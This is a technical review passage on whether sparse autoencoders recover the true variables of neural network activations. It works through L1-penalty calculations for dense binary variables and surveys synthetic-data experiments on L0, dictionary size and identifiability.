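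Known guarantees for SAEs under superposition require stricter conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an SAE's best solution is unique and recovers the true variables as their density approaches zero. At ordinary densities, and for the geometric arrangements found in toy models, one best solution has the right directions but gives the wrong strengths. In the paper's example, three variables share two dimensions and have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, with the last two pointing in opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable only if the number present in each data point is capped.

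### SAEs that agree with each other

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) replace the question of whether an SAE's variables are the true ones with a question that researchers can test on any network. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that matching dictionaries don't guarantee matching codes, because two encoders can use the same dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents.

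The positive theorem requires low reconstruction error and latents that are close to perpendicular whenever they occur in the same input or in a pair of inputs. The latents must also occur in varied combinations, with strengths that spread over a continuous range. Dense latents can meet the condition on angles, since a set of perpendicular directions satisfies it even if all of them are active. But a code of pure on-off values does not meet the condition on strengths, so the theorem again does not cover dense switches.

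Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE by allowing negative activations, penalizing overlap between latents that fire together, and giving the encoder several steps instead of one. On synthetic data with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the average cosine between matched latents from different runs rose from 0.61 to 0.999, and the overlap between the sets of active latents rose from 11% to 99.7%. Part of that gain comes from the data. The directions often had negative strengths, and an ordinary TopK SAE with 4,096 latents had too few to use a separate one for each sign of each direction.

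On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the full version had the lowest reconstruction error but was slightly less consistent than the ordinary TopK SAE, with an overlap of 38% against 40%. Allowing negative activations without the other changes gave the highest overlap, at 63%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the multistep encoder is hard to optimise.

They call agreement between runs a "bare minimum". Agreement doesn't show that the runs found the true variables, because separate runs, like SAEs of different sizes, could agree by finding the same clusters in the data.

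### What counts as a true variable

The variables that generated a synthetic dataset are a fair standard for an SAE only if the data can be used to distinguish them from the alternatives. A round cloud looks the same along any set of perpendicular axes, so an SAE isn't at fault for missing the original ones. Missing two independent switches is at least a limitation, because another method could find them.

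A hand-built network has true variables by construction, because its weights fix what each later step reads. For a trained network, the task only suggests candidates. A candidate counts as true if a linear probe can read it and if changing it along a fixed direction alters later computation as expected from its role, without disturbing the other variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal tests of this kind as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that a pass-or-fail verdict does not allow for partly correct explanations. Testing rival descriptions on the same network is therefore useful, as in the dispute over which variables an Othello-playing network uses.

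If two descriptions pass equally well, an SAE that finds either one has succeeded. The order and scale of its latents don't matter, and the SAE may use two latents for a variable that can be positive or negative.

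## What the sparsity penalty rewards when binary variables are often on

Sparsity helps single out one set of directions when inputs tend to activate one coordinate at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this is because most rotations then make the code denser. Binary variables that are often on don't meet that condition. If two independent variables are each on half the time, both are on for a quarter of inputs, and on those inputs the penalty can favour a different code.

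Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, raised an early version of this concern. Suppose a layer has three true variables, two of them common and often active together, and the third rare. An SAE with three latents might use them for "the first alone", "the second alone" and "both together", and leave out the rare variable, because one latent is then active instead of two whenever the common variables occur together. Till's argument is qualitative, but the gain is easy to calculate for on-off variables.

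### Two fair bits

This result is derived for an idealised system, not measured in an experiment. The system has two independent binary variables, or bits, each on for half of inputs. When a bit is on, it adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, and the two bits' vectors are perpendicular. As in an ordinary SAE, latents can't be negative and decoder columns have length 1. Both codes in the table reconstruct every activation exactly, so their losses differ only through L1, the sum of the latents' values, which the penalty multiplies by λ.

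| Bits on | Share of inputs | Activation | L1 with one latent per bit | L1 with one latent per nonzero state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1/4 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1/4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1/4 | (1, 1) | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.414 |
| Mean | | | 1 | 0.854 |

The true code has one latent per bit, while the state code has a third, composed latent with direction (1, 1)/√2. The state code has a lower L0, 0.75 compared with 1, because it never activates more than one latent at a time.

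Because decoder columns have length 1, a latent's activation is the length of what it adds to the reconstruction. The true code reconstructs (1, 1) with two latents that each add one side of a unit square, for a total activation of 2. The composed latent adds the diagonal directly, so its activation is only √2, or about 1.41.

If each bit is on with probability p, both are on with probability p², and the state code lowers the mean L1 by

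(2 − √2)p² ≈ 0.586p²

The true code's mean L1 is 2p, so this is a reduction of about 15% at p = 0.5, 3% at p = 0.1 and 0.3% at p = 0.01. The reward for composed latents becomes very small for rare bits but never reaches zero. If the bits depend on each other, the probability that both are on replaces p², so the reduction is zero for mutually exclusive bits and larger for positively correlated bits than for independent ones.

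Exact reconstruction is a simplification, because the L1 penalty makes an SAE understate its activations, but accounting for this doesn't change the ranking. With the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λL1 and no offset, the best activation for a latent is λ/2 below its exact value. When both bits are on, the true code then has a loss of 2λ − λ²/2, and the state code has a loss of √2λ − λ²/4. The state code has the lower loss at every λ below 2, and at λ = 2 the latents for single bits stop activating.

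### Whether an encoder can detect combinations

A cheaper code is of no use to an SAE whose encoder can't compute it. An SAE's encoder has only one layer, and each latent has to stay silent when the wrong combination is on. One reader of Till's post raised this problem: an activation with only the first bit on still has a component along the diagonal, so the "both" latent needs a negative bias to stay off. Another reader supplied a working encoder. For bits with activation (x₁, x₂), this version does the job:

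first only = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

second only = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

both = √2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

When both bits are on, the first two latents cancel to 0 and the third has activation √2. When only one bit is on, the third has activation ReLU(0) = 0.

The same method works for any number of bits. Suppose the target state has a particular set of m bits on and the rest of the group off. Its detector sums the bits in the set, subtracts all the others, subtracts m − 1, applies a ReLU and multiplies by √m. The ReLU's input is 1 for the target state and 0 or less for every other state.

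Bits are an unusually easy case for the encoder. If the two strengths can take any value between 0 and 1, the code with the lowest sparsity penalty for the same three directions activates the diagonal latent at √2 times the smaller strength. A single ReLU can't compute the smaller of two freely varying numbers, so an ordinary SAE could have the directions of the state code and still be unable to compute the activations that minimize the penalty.

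### Sixty-four bits and a limited dictionary

Giving each state its own latent soon becomes impossible as the number of bits grows. With 64 fair bits, it would reduce the average L0 from 32 to almost exactly 1, but it would require about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ latents, one for each nonzero state.

An SAE can go part of the way by splitting the bits into groups and giving each group its own state code. With n bits in groups of g, that takes

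(n/g)(2^g − 1) latents

and the average number active is

L0 = (n/g)(1 − 2^−g)

For 64 fair bits this gives:

| Bits per group | Latents | L0 | Mean L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true code) | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 96 | 24 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 240 | 15 | 21.4 |
| 8 | 2,040 | 8.0 | 15.7 |
| 16 | 262,140 | 4.0 | 11.2 |

If the layer has width 64, a dictionary four times as large, which is a quite ordinary relative size, has room for groups of four. With 240 latents, an SAE can then represent all 64 bits perfectly using a code that halves L0 and cuts L1 by a third compared with using one latent per bit, but no latent in that code stands for a bit. When the bits are independent, the data don't favour one grouping over another, so separate runs could easily group them differently.

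The drop in mean L1 per added latent shrinks quickly as the groups get larger, though. It is 0.146 from single bits to pairs, 0.041 from pairs to groups of four, and 0.003 from groups of four to groups of eight. An SAE that has other variables to represent may do better to use its latents for those.

With λ at 0.1, if a missing bit is on for more than about 1.6% of inputs, a spare latent lowers the loss more by representing that bit than by combining a pair of fair bits. With λ at 0.01, the threshold is about 0.15%. But in a system of only 64 bits, no bits are missing once each has a latent.

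Recent theory supports the emphasis on spare latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses the same objective with a free offset, but lets the codes take whatever values are best instead of requiring an encoder to compute them. It derives a condition that any locally optimal dictionary must meet. The condition holds if, whenever one variable is off, the others still range over all their values. Independent bits do this however dense they are, so a dictionary with exactly 64 latents, one per bit, meets this necessary condition for a local minimum. In small experiments with two latents, the latents mixed the variables only where the condition predicted they would.

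A spare latent changes this result. Dorrell also shows that using a spare latent lowers the loss if any activation has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2, where λ is the penalty per unit of latent activation. With perpendicular directions, shrinkage leaves an error of λ/2 along each active latent. When two latents are active, these errors combine to a length of 0.71λ, which is above the threshold. So the true code is never the best one if two variables are ever on together and the SAE has a spare latent. Density affects only how much the SAE gains by leaving the true code, through the factor p².

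Dorrell finds that, in the limit, the best dictionary has one latent for each ray of data, meaning each direction from the offset in which data points lie. For binary variables, each ray corresponds to one state, or combination of values. A reader of Till's post had already described this limit as maximal splitting and noted that it takes exponentially many latents.

### What the offset does

The calculation so far has placed the SAE's offset b at the point where every bit is off, but training can move it. Suppose a bit is on for 90% of inputs. If the offset includes the bit's vector, the reconstruction has the bit on by default, and a latent pointing the opposite way fires on the 10% of inputs where the bit is off. The mean L1 for this bit falls from 0.9 to 0.1. For two such bits, the mean L1 saved by a composed latent falls from 0.47 to 0.006.

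For an SAE with a trainable offset, a bit with density 90% is therefore no harder than one with density 10%, and the hardest density is one half. At that density the offset can't help the true code, because its average distance to the "off" and "on" values is 0.5 wherever it lies between them. Without a trainable offset, the reward for composed latents keeps growing as density rises to 1.

Unlike a binary variable, a graded variable can need two latents. Dorrell shows that, when λ is small, a single variable needs one latent if it sits at its lowest value on more than half of inputs. If it is above its lowest value on more than half of inputs, with varying strengths, the best offset is its median and the SAE needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below. A bit that is on 90% of the time needs only one latent because its median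 is one of its two values, so the other value is the only one that differs from the median.

With several bits, the offset helps the state code more than the true one. In Dorrell's analysis, the best offset for small λ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. For two fair bits, the data are the corners of a square and the geometric median is its centre. Every corner is 0.707 from the centre, so a state code with four latents, one for each state including "neither", has a mean L1 of 0.707. The true code's mean L1 stays at 1. The offset raises the state code's L0, because one latent is now active on every input.

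As the density p increases, the geometric median stays at the "neither" corner until p reaches about 0.34. Below that density, the code with three latents and its offset at that corner has the lowest sparsity penalty. Between 0.34 and 0.66, the best offset lies inside the square.

The gain also grows with group size. With the offset at the centre, the mean L1 for a group of g fair bits is √g/2, compared with g/2 for the true code. For 64 bits in groups of four, 256 latents give a mean L1 of 16, which is half that of the true code and below the 21.4 possible with the offset at a corner.

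These two versions of the state code would differ greatly on a score based on angles. With the offset at the corner, each group of four bits has four latents that each fire only when one particular bit is on and the other three are off. Their directions are the true directions, so all 64 bits have a match with a cosine of 1, which would indicate complete success. But each of these latents fires on only an eighth of the inputs where its bit is on, so its F1 is 0.22, compared with 0.67 for a latent that is always on. With the offset at the centre, no latent has a cosine above 0.5 with any bit. Both versions still contain all the information. With the corner offset, for example, rescaling and adding up the eight latents in a group that include a given bit recovers that bit exactly.

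### Two pairs of features in a plane

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's worry in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Their data had four features in two pairs, which they compared to colours and shapes. Every input contained exactly one feature from each pair, chosen at random, so each feature was on in half the inputs and each of the four combinations occurred in a quarter of them. Active features had random strengths between 0 and 1. In one dataset the two active features always had equal strength, and in the other their strengths were independent.

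They first trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress these four features into two dimensions. It placed the members of each pair in opposite directions, with the two pairs on perpendicular axes. This counts as superposition because four directions share a plane, but the network loses no information, since the members of a pair never occur together.

They then trained SAEs on the points in this plane, with five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 and five values of λ from 0.01 to 1. In the equal-strength data, most latents pointed away from the axes, and only one of five runs at one setting found any true feature. With independent strengths, the SAEs almost always learned the four diagonals, one for each combination, across the settings. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low λ found true features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss by learning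 the diagonals.

A penalty on the similarity between decoder directions, which Till had proposed as a remedy, didn't help. The four diagonals are as perpendicular to each other as the four true directions, so the penalty favors neither set. In some runs it made two latents collapse onto the same direction.

In another variant, three quarters of inputs contained only one feature. Each feature appeared alone on 18.75% of inputs, and each combination on 6.25%. SAEs found the true features more often than before, but not reliably, and with no clear trend across learning rates or values of λ. Anders and colleagues concluded that the L1 penalty can produce composed latents even when most inputs contain a single true feature.

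### Principal components or total activation

Readers disputed what the experiment had shown. One objected that the data contained no trace of the experimenters' axes, but the dataset with independent strengths does contain one, because its strengths are independent only along those axes.

Another reader argued that both datasets favour the diagonals, because these are the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. An SAE would follow them because it could then use smaller activations. Anders accepted this correction for both datasets and called the equal-strength data badly constructed, since its natural features were the combinations.

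The part about principal components doesn't hold up. Take the independent strengths, with the two axes as u and v, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each has variance 1/3 and they are uncorrelated, so the variance along a direction at angle θ is

(cos²θ)/3 + (sin²θ)/3 = 1/3

The variance is 1/3 in every direction, so the data have no preferred principal components. The equal-strength data lie only on the two diagonals, but their variance is also 1/3 in every direction because the four combinations are equally common and their correlations cancel.

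The part about smaller activations is right, and it is enough by itself. Principal components depend on squared strengths, whereas the L1 penalty depends on absolute ones. For the independent strengths, latents along the axes have a total activation of |u| + |v|, with a mean of 1. Latents along the diagonals have a total of √2 times the larger of |u| and |v|. The larger of the two averages 2/3, so the mean is about 0.943. For a cross of four latents rotated by θ from the axes, up to 45°, the mean L1 is

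cos θ + sin²θ / (3 cos θ)

which falls steadily from 1 to 0.943. Among all such crosses, the true axes are the most expensive and the diagonals the cheapest.

L0 does not favor the diagonals here, since almost every point needs two active latents under either code. A TopK SAE with k = 2 could reconstruct the data perfectly with the axes or the diagonals, so its loss would not favor either. The result with independent strengths thus depends on using L1 to measure sparsity. With equal strengths, the diagonals have both a lower mean L1 than the axes (0.707 against 1) and a lower L0 (1 against 2).

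In the variant with single features, the penalty instead favours the true features if the network keeps the same cross-shaped arrangement. An input with a single feature then has a mean L1 of 0.5 with latents along the axes and 0.707 with latents along the diagonals. When three quarters of inputs have a single feature, the mean L1 over all inputs is 0.625 for the axes and 0.766 for the diagonals. The true features give the lower L1 once single-feature inputs make up more than about 22% of the total. The composed latents that Anders and colleagues still found in this variant therefore look like failures of training.

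The experiment is also a special case. Two pairs have as many combinations as features, so an SAE needs no extra latents to represent the combinations. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features as the sets grow.

### When training doesn't reach the cheapest code

Training won't necessarily find a code just because it has a lower loss than another. Till made this point about the equal-strength data, where the best solution is exactly diagonal for any λ, but few of the trained SAEs came close to it. Till suspected that SAEs with so few parameters get stuck in local minima.

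Much larger experiments have the same problem. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated data from 256 variables in 64 dimensions, each active on at most 1 input in 32. Some variables were active only when a partner was. For such a pair, when the codes can take any values, the theoretical optimum under an L1 penalty is one latent for the partner and one for the two combined. No latent merged two variables this way in 200 runs, or in another 3,300 with a more common optimiser, and no SAE recovered all the true variables.

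The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes in the original 200 runs were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. In those runs, the typical variable's best match had a cosine between about 0.5 and 0.7. Training twice as long at the setting with the closest matches raised the typical cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729.

Plascencia's variables were sparse, graded and in superposition, and the SAEs had no decoder offset, so these runs don't test the prediction about fair bits. They are still evidence against assuming that a trained SAE learns the latents that minimise the loss. There is also no general theory of which latents those are. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem the question of when every minimiser of an L1 objective recovers the true directions and when it merges directions that occur together.

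For fair bits, the L1 calculation shows that the loss does not favour the true code once an SAE has spare latents. Experiments are needed to show whether SAEs trained on such data actually learn combinations. Poor settings can also produce mixed latents, which complicates the test. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found this when L0 was too low.

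## Whether wrong training settings explain the failures: tests on synthetic data

A third view is that SAEs can find dense variables as well as sparse ones, and that mixed latents mostly result from training with the wrong L0, penalty or dictionary size. If so, better settings should eliminate the failures. Synthetic data are well suited to testing this because the experimenters know the true L0.

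### Early success with sparse variables

In the first recovery experiments, in 2022, an L1-trained SAE with 512 latents found nearly all the directions of 512 synthetic variables. The directions were random, in a 256-dimensional space. Some variables were more frequent than others, and an average of five were active at once, so the average density was about 1%. The result surprised the experimenters, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well without finding the directions.

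The SAEs recovered the variables well over a roughly tenfold range of penalties and poorly outside it. When the penalty was too weak, they had low reconstruction error but learned the wrong directions. Dictionary size mattered less, since SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as variables still found almost all of the variables, although larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties.

These variables were sparse and outnumbered the dimensions, which is the case SAEs were meant for. One reader suggested testing SAEs on data that clearly have few variables, such as random points in a square, to see whether they would find features that weren't there. The experimenters replied that they were curious about the result too.

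### An L0 that is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* makes the best case that wrong training settings explain the failures, and it tests variables that are few and dense. Its main system has 50 variables with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. Densities fall steadily from 34.5% for the most frequent variable to 5% for the rarest, and about 11 variables are active on an average input. The variables are randomly correlated, so some tend to occur together and others apart.

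The SAEs have 50 latents and use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of the k largest for each input. This fixes the average L0 but lets individual inputs use more or fewer latents.

With L0 at 11, the SAE learned all 50 variables exactly. With L0 at 5, every latent contained parts of several variables, and the latents for frequent variables were affected most. With L0 at 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed variables together.

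The bad result at L0 = 5 wasn't a failure of training, because the trained SAE reconstructed the data better than the true dictionary, an SAE with the true directions built in and the same limit on L0. In the paper's comparison over 100,000 samples, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary did, although their latents barely resembled the variables. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here that comparison would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

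An example from the paper's proof shows why. It has two perpendicular variables of strength 1 and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The first variable is on alone for 40% of inputs, both are on for another 40%, and neither is on for the remaining 20%. With the true directions, the SAE loses one variable whenever both are on, so its average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the first latent by 32° towards the second variable lowers the error to 0.15, because the latent reconstructs the pair much better and the first variable alone only a little worse. The error falls to zero if the first latent keeps its true direction and the second points along the diagonal between the two variables, which makes the second a composed latent for "both".

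Similarly, when 11 variables are active but the SAE can use only five latents, a latent can reconstruct part of what the limit leaves out by including a share of the variables that usually occur with its own.

A smaller system in the same paper shows that even a slightly low L0 can cause mixing. It has five perpendicular variables in 20 dimensions, each with a density of 40%, so two are active on average. The SAE started from the true dictionary, with L0 at 1.8 instead of 2, and training moved it away. When the first variable had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, the latents for the other four all picked up some of the first variable. When the correlation was −0.4, they picked up a negative amount of it. When the correlation was zero, the latents didn't mix. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents in the correlated systems became almost unrecognisable. The proof predicts mixing even for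 independent variables, but it leaves out the biases that real SAEs have, which may be why the experiment differs.

Setting L0 too high causes trouble for another reason. A latent can then contain a negative amount of some other variable, and the reconstruction is still exact as long as that variable's own latent fires to cancel it. This only requires one more active latent, which a high L0 allows.

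### How the decoder reveals a wrong L0

The paper also offers a way to detect a bad L0 without knowing the true variables. In a good SAE, most latents are nearly perpendicular to most activations, because the variables they stand for are usually absent. A latent that mixes many variables overlaps with whichever of them are active. The test projects a batch of b activations onto all the decoder directions, sorts the results from highest to lowest, and takes the value at position n × b, where n is somewhat larger than any plausible L0. A lower value indicates less mixing.

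In the 50-variable system, the experimenters trained SAEs with L0 from 2 to 25, five at each setting. The score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18, and it rose slowly just above 11. A later version of the paper replaces this score with the average cosine similarity between decoder directions, which also has its minimum near the true L0, even when the 50 variables are represented in only 40 dimensions. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent variables are active on average, but the latents still contained traces of the other variables.

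On the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the similarity score rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. SAEs near that point were also best at detecting known concepts from a few latents at a time. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most SAEs in use are too sparse. It also warns that the score is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. On Gemma-2-2b, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

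In a dense system with 64 switches, each on half the time, and one latent per switch, half of the latents should overlap strongly with any given activation, so the assumption behind the projection test fails. The similarity score avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish the true directions from any other set of perpendicular directions.

### Dense variables at the right L0

The variables in the five-variable system are few, dense and not in superposition, and the SAE recovered them perfectly with L0 at 2. The 50-variable system has the same properties in a milder form, with an average density of around 20%, and the SAE recovered its variables too. This is direct evidence that density alone doesn't prevent an SAE from recovering the true variables.

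These tests were easier than they might have been because each SAE had exactly as many latents as there were variables. In the two-bit calculation, the L1 penalty rewarded composed latents only when the SAE had a latent to spare. People normally use larger dictionaries, but neither system was tested with one.

The other advantage was BatchTopK, which can use two latents on one input and none on another. If two independent switches add perpendicular vectors of length 1 and are each on half the time, the average number on is one, so k = 1 matches the true L0. But both switches are on for a quarter of inputs, and an ordinary TopK SAE with k = 1 and one latent per switch then loses one of them, for an average squared error of 0.25. Adding a third, composed latent for "both" removes this error and so gives a lower loss. With BatchTopK, one latent per switch already reconstructs almost everything.

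With 64 such switches, more than 32 are on for 45% of inputs. On those inputs, an ordinary TopK SAE with k = 32 and one latent per switch would have to leave out at least one switch that is on. Raising k to cover the inputs with the most switches on would remove this error, but on other inputs the SAE would then have more latents than it needs, as it does when L0 is too high. The SAE therefore needs the right average L0 and a number of active latents that can vary from input to input.

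In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent fires only above its own threshold, and a penalty controls how many fire. In the 50-variable system, the L0 of these SAEs stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties. A suitable design may therefore reach the right L0 without anyone knowing it in advance, at least when the dictionary is the right size.

### Density combined with superposition

Cui and colleagues' theory seems to suggest the opposite, since it guarantees full recovery only as density approaches zero. The strength of this evidence about density depends on the theory's assumptions. It assumes that the variables are independent and equally frequent, that they always outnumber the dimensions, and that no two of their directions overlap positively. It also assumes that the encoder and decoder share their weights, have no biases, and train on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty.

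In another of their examples, three variables have directions 120° apart in a plane and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of the error comes from the network's compression, which has already lost information. Equal amounts of all three variables cancel out, so the true strengths give the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and no method could distinguish the two sets of strengths from the activation alone. The SAE then adds its own error, since 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have reconstructed the activation exactly.

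Neither problem arises without superposition. If the variables' directions are all perpendicular, an encoder that uses those directions computes every variable's strength correctly at any density. The failures in this theory therefore require both density and superposition, so the theory doesn't imply that an SAE would miss the squares of a board in a layer with enough dimensions to represent them all without superposition.

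The uniqueness result also seems to need some limit on sparsity. Four independent variables in two opposite pairs, as in the toy network of Anders and colleagues, satisfy the stated assumptions. But latents on the diagonals reconstruct every activation as exactly as latents on the axes, so reconstruction error alone can't distinguish the two dictionaries.

Cui and colleagues also ran the only experiment here that varied density across its whole range. They compressed 200 independent variables into 20 dimensions and trained SAEs with 200 latents. As the variables became rarer, fewer of them activated the same latent, as the theory predicts. But at most 40 directions in 20 dimensions can avoid positive overlap, so the 200 variables can't all have had the geometry that the theorems assume. The system is also heavily superposed, with ten variables per dimension.

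Their remedy is to reweight the reconstruction error. The loss becomes

‖Γ(x − x̂)‖²

where Γ multiplies the error in each dimension of the activation by its own weight. Dimensions that many variables share get smaller weights, so that interference there has less influence on training. Since nobody can observe this sharing directly, the synthetic experiment sets the weights from the variance of each dimension.

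For dense variables, the reweighted SAE estimated the true strengths more accurately than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed the activations about equally well. On the language model Pythia-160M, a version of the method raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across twelve layers. The improvement is modest, since the method can't recover information lost in the network's compression, and a more interpretable latent isn't necessarily closer to a true variable.

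### Failures with the correct L0

If a wrong L0 were the only cause of the failures, an SAE with the right L0 and dictionary size should succeed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using data with 3,200 independent variables in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 variables active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

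In one version, every variable had a density of 0.625%. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the variables. For instance, only 3 of the 3,200 variables matched a latent in the BatchTopK SAE with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, the ordinary TopK SAE, recovered 99.9% of the variables.

In the other version, densities ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, which is closer to the uneven frequencies seen in practice. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the variables, and the other three recovered 7–9%. The variables they found were almost all among the most frequent.

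This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the third view, because SAEs with the right L0 and dictionary size still missed variables. It also doesn't support blaming density, since the SAEs found the densest variables and missed the rare ones.

TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find equally frequent variables, so the other designs or their training must have been at fault. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active latents on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. In the two-switch example, however, the strict limit instead creates the reward for a composed latent. The best design may therefore depend on whether the variables are sparse and crowded together or dense and few.

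The same paper shows how hard such a failure would be to notice in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on language models while holding some parts at or near random values. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on three common tests:

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
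|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A good score on these tests therefore can't confirm that someone chose the right settings.

Most of the 16,384 variables in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial test set belong to trees in which a specific variable, such as a breed of dog, can be active only when a more general one is. There are also weaker correlations across the whole set.

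They trained five designs with L0 from 15 to 45, a range that includes the true value of 34, and no setting came close to perfect detection. A higher L0 made latents fire on more of the inputs where their variable was present, but also on more inputs where it was absent. The Matryoshka SAE had the best detection and angle scores, despite relatively poor reconstruction. It trains the first few latents to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on, which pushes general variables into the early latents.

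Changing L0 therefore didn't repair the SAEs, but they were also too small by design, with only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of variables. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect any SAE for a language model to be too small as well. They note that with a dictionary this small, training favors latents that absorb variables with no latent of their own. The imperfect scores don't show how a large dictionary would do on a system with few variables, where latents would outnumber variables.

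The tests also varied the layer's width from 256 to 1,536, with L0 fixed at 25. Narrower layers have more superposition, which lowered the explained variance of every design except one that selects its latents one after another. That design explained more variance in narrower layers, but its angle and detection scores got worse. Changing the correlations, densities and tree depth did not change the ranking of the designs, and Matryoshka SAEs stayed ahead on angles and detection. Stronger correlations slightly improved reconstruction and slightly worsened detection, as one would expect from the mixing described in *Sparse but Wrong*.

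### Failures that better settings might repair

The runs described earlier had near-perfect reconstruction but little recovery, an outcome Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. Between 75 and 123 latents were active on an average input in a layer of width 64, counting even very small activations, while the data had only four to eight active variables per input.

A defender of the third view could fairly say that none of these SAEs had the right L0. The experiment set a sparsity penalty instead of setting L0 directly. Even the strongest penalty was only about half the weakest one that worked in 2022, after adjusting for how the two losses are scaled and for the strength of the variables. But the systems differ in width and crowding, so the range that worked in 2022 may not apply here. A stronger penalty didn't reliably help, either. The typical best cosine for a variable peaked at 0.727 with a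 penalty of 0.003 and fell to 0.584 at 0.01, where the code also became denser.

Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents helped more, but it raised the share of variables with a close match only from 0.1% to 3.6%. Nesting, where one variable appears only with another, made little difference. But nested variables were also much rarer, at about 0.1% instead of 3%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of nesting from that of density. All of these variables were sparse, so in the diffuse phase SAEs fail on the kind of data they were designed for.

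Bal's causal audit at first seems to show clearly that settings matter. The network compressed 32 independent variables, each with a density of 5%, into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. The SAEs had 128 latents, more than enough for every variable. The table gives the average share of the 22 variables that had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90.

| SAE | L0 | Variables matched |
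|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4 | 100% |
| TopK | 6 | 53% |
| TopK | 9 | 23% |
| TopK | 13 | 11% |
| L1, strongest penalty | 4.4 | 77% |
| L1, weakest penalty | 14.7 | 15% |

On an average input, only about one of the 22 variables is active, so every L0 in the table is too high, and recovery falls as L0 rises further above the true value. The data were the same at every L0, so density can't explain the difference in recovery.

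The size of the effect is uncertain, however. When Bal retrained the SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure, the one with k = 13 matched 18 of the 22 variables, or 82%. The earlier SAE, which was meant to have the same configuration, matched 11%. Bal explains that the new procedure converged to different weights, and warns that such counts don't carry over from one trained SAE to another.

In the rerun, two of the 22 matched latents in the SAE with k = 4 still never fired for their variable. This happens because the network has opposite pairs and the SAE can't use negative activations, so changing k alone might not fix it. The SAE would need a second latent pointing the opposite way.

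The audit also found that, among latents that fired, a latent's cosine with a variable predicted how selectively the variable responded to switching off the latent. The correlation was 0.86 for k = 4 but only 0.47 for k = 13. Cosine is therefore a less reliable guide for the k = 13 SAE, whose settings are most in doubt.

### Which properties the experiments varied

| Experiment | Variables | Width | Density | Correlation | What changed |
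|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recovery tests, 2022 | 512 | 256 | about 1% on average | linked probabilities | penalty, dictionary size |
| *Sparse but Wrong*, small | 5 | 20 | 40% | −0.5 to 0.5 with one variable | L0, correlation |
| *Sparse but Wrong*, large | 50 | 100 or 40 | 5–34.5% | random | L0, width, dictionary size |
| Cui and colleagues | 200 | 20 | 0–100% | none | density, loss weights |
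| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 0.6%, or 0.0003–6% | none | spread of densities, SAE design |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 256–1,536 | 0.05–40% in the standard set | random, plus trees | L0, width, correlation, density, SAE design |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 3%, or 0.1% if nested | nested pairs | penalty, dictionary size, nesting together with density |
| Bal | 32 | 8 | 5% | none | L0, penalty |

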